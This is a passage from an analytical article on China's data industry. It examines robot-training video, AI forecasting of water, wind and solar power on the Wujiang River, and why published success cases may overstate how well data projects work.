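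In this case, investment in AI is clearly driving growth in the data industry. The recordings may also speed up AI, but hours of video don't prove that. A developer could test it by training one copy of a model with Benyuan's recordings and another without them, then counting how many plates each robot washes and breaks in kitchens that weren't in the training data.

### The Wujiang River: forecasting water, wind and sun

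Guizhou Wujiang Hydropower Development has connected its hydropower stations, wind farms and solar plants along the Wujiang River to a single digital system. Fan Sheng, the company's deputy general manager, described the system at the Guiyang fair.

The company gathered weather records, river measurements, readings from its wind and solar plants, and grid operating data. It cleaned the data and put it into common formats, then trained several models on years of local records. The models now forecast conditions up to 15 days ahead, and the forecasts go directly into the grid's system for planning generation.

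Such forecasts are useful because operators can store water in a reservoir but can't store wind. If the models predict three windy days, the operator can hold back water and use it when the wind drops. If they predict heavy rain, the operator can run the turbines harder beforehand to make room in the reservoir, so less water goes over the dam unused. On a river with several dams, water released from one later reaches the next, so a mistake upstream can affect all the dams downstream.

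Fan gave these accuracy figures from the company's own tests. The last column shows what each forecast's error would have been a year earlier if the forecast had since improved by 4 percentage points.

| Forecast | Accuracy | Error | Error a year earlier, if the gain applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind power | 91.95% | 8.05% | about 12% |
| Solar power | 94.54% | 5.46% | about 9.5% |
| River inflow | 94.1% | 5.9% | about 9.9% |

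Xinhua lists the accuracies of the three forecasts, ending with river inflow, and then adds "an improvement of about 4 percentage points year on year". This could refer to all three or to inflow alone. Inflow alone is the safer reading, because three different forecasts are unlikely to have improved by the same amount. A four-point gain would have cut the error in the inflow forecast by about 40%.

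The meaning of these accuracy figures depends on how the company calculated them. Forecasters in China often measure the error as a share of a plant's maximum capacity instead of its actual output. Suppose a wind farm with a capacity of 100 megawatts is expected to produce 28 megawatts and produces 20. The error is 8% of capacity, so the forecast counts as 92% accurate, although it was 40% too high. Solar forecasts can also score well if the test includes night hours, when it is easy to predict that a plant will produce no power.

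Accuracy also normally falls as forecasts reach further ahead. An accuracy of 94% would be much more impressive for river inflow in two weeks' time than for tomorrow's. Xinhua gives one figure per forecast without a time horizon, so the three figures may not apply to the 15-day forecasts.

A comparison with the previous year is a reasonable start, but the weather may have been easier to predict in the second year. The company also changed both its data and its models, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the data. It could separate these effects by running the old and new models on the same past days, first with the old data and then with the combined data. The most useful result for the company would be how much extra electricity it generated from the same water.

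This case is still the strongest of the three because it involves a specific product, a reported improvement and a clear reason why local data should help, since no public website contains years of readings from these dams and turbines. But if the company's own engineers did the work, little of it would count towards the data industry's output, even if it helped generate more electricity.

### How typical are the successes?

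Most published cases come from people with a reason to present them well. Fan was speaking at a trade fair that officials use to promote the data industry, and Duan's company sells robot data. The National Data Administration also selects examples. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission mentions 100 official use cases in fields such as agriculture, healthcare and transport. A system in Wuhan used public traffic data to improve drug deliveries and warehouse management.

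Nobody has published the number of attempts behind the Administration's 760 typical uses of data. That total would be an excellent result from 1,000 attempts, but from 100,000 it would mean that more than 99% had failed to produce a case worth publicising. Most cases also lack a comparison group. Deliveries in Wuhan might have become faster anyway if the city had opened new roads or the companies had hired more drivers.

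Official collections seldom include failures. These usually become public when a regulator intervenes or a lawyer describes a deal that fell through, as happened with data-backed securities and the car park data in Zhejiang. Both were failures of finance and show little about whether data improves AI. Zigong's labelling base is a milder example from the data trade itself. By March 2025, reported employment there was less than a third of the positions firms had promised, though the base was still growing and more of the positions may have been filled later.

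The government's 140 dataset-building tasks would allow a fairer test, because officials assigned them before anyone knew which would succeed. If officials published the results of all 140, including any abandoned ones, readers could see how often a project like the one on the Wujiang River works.
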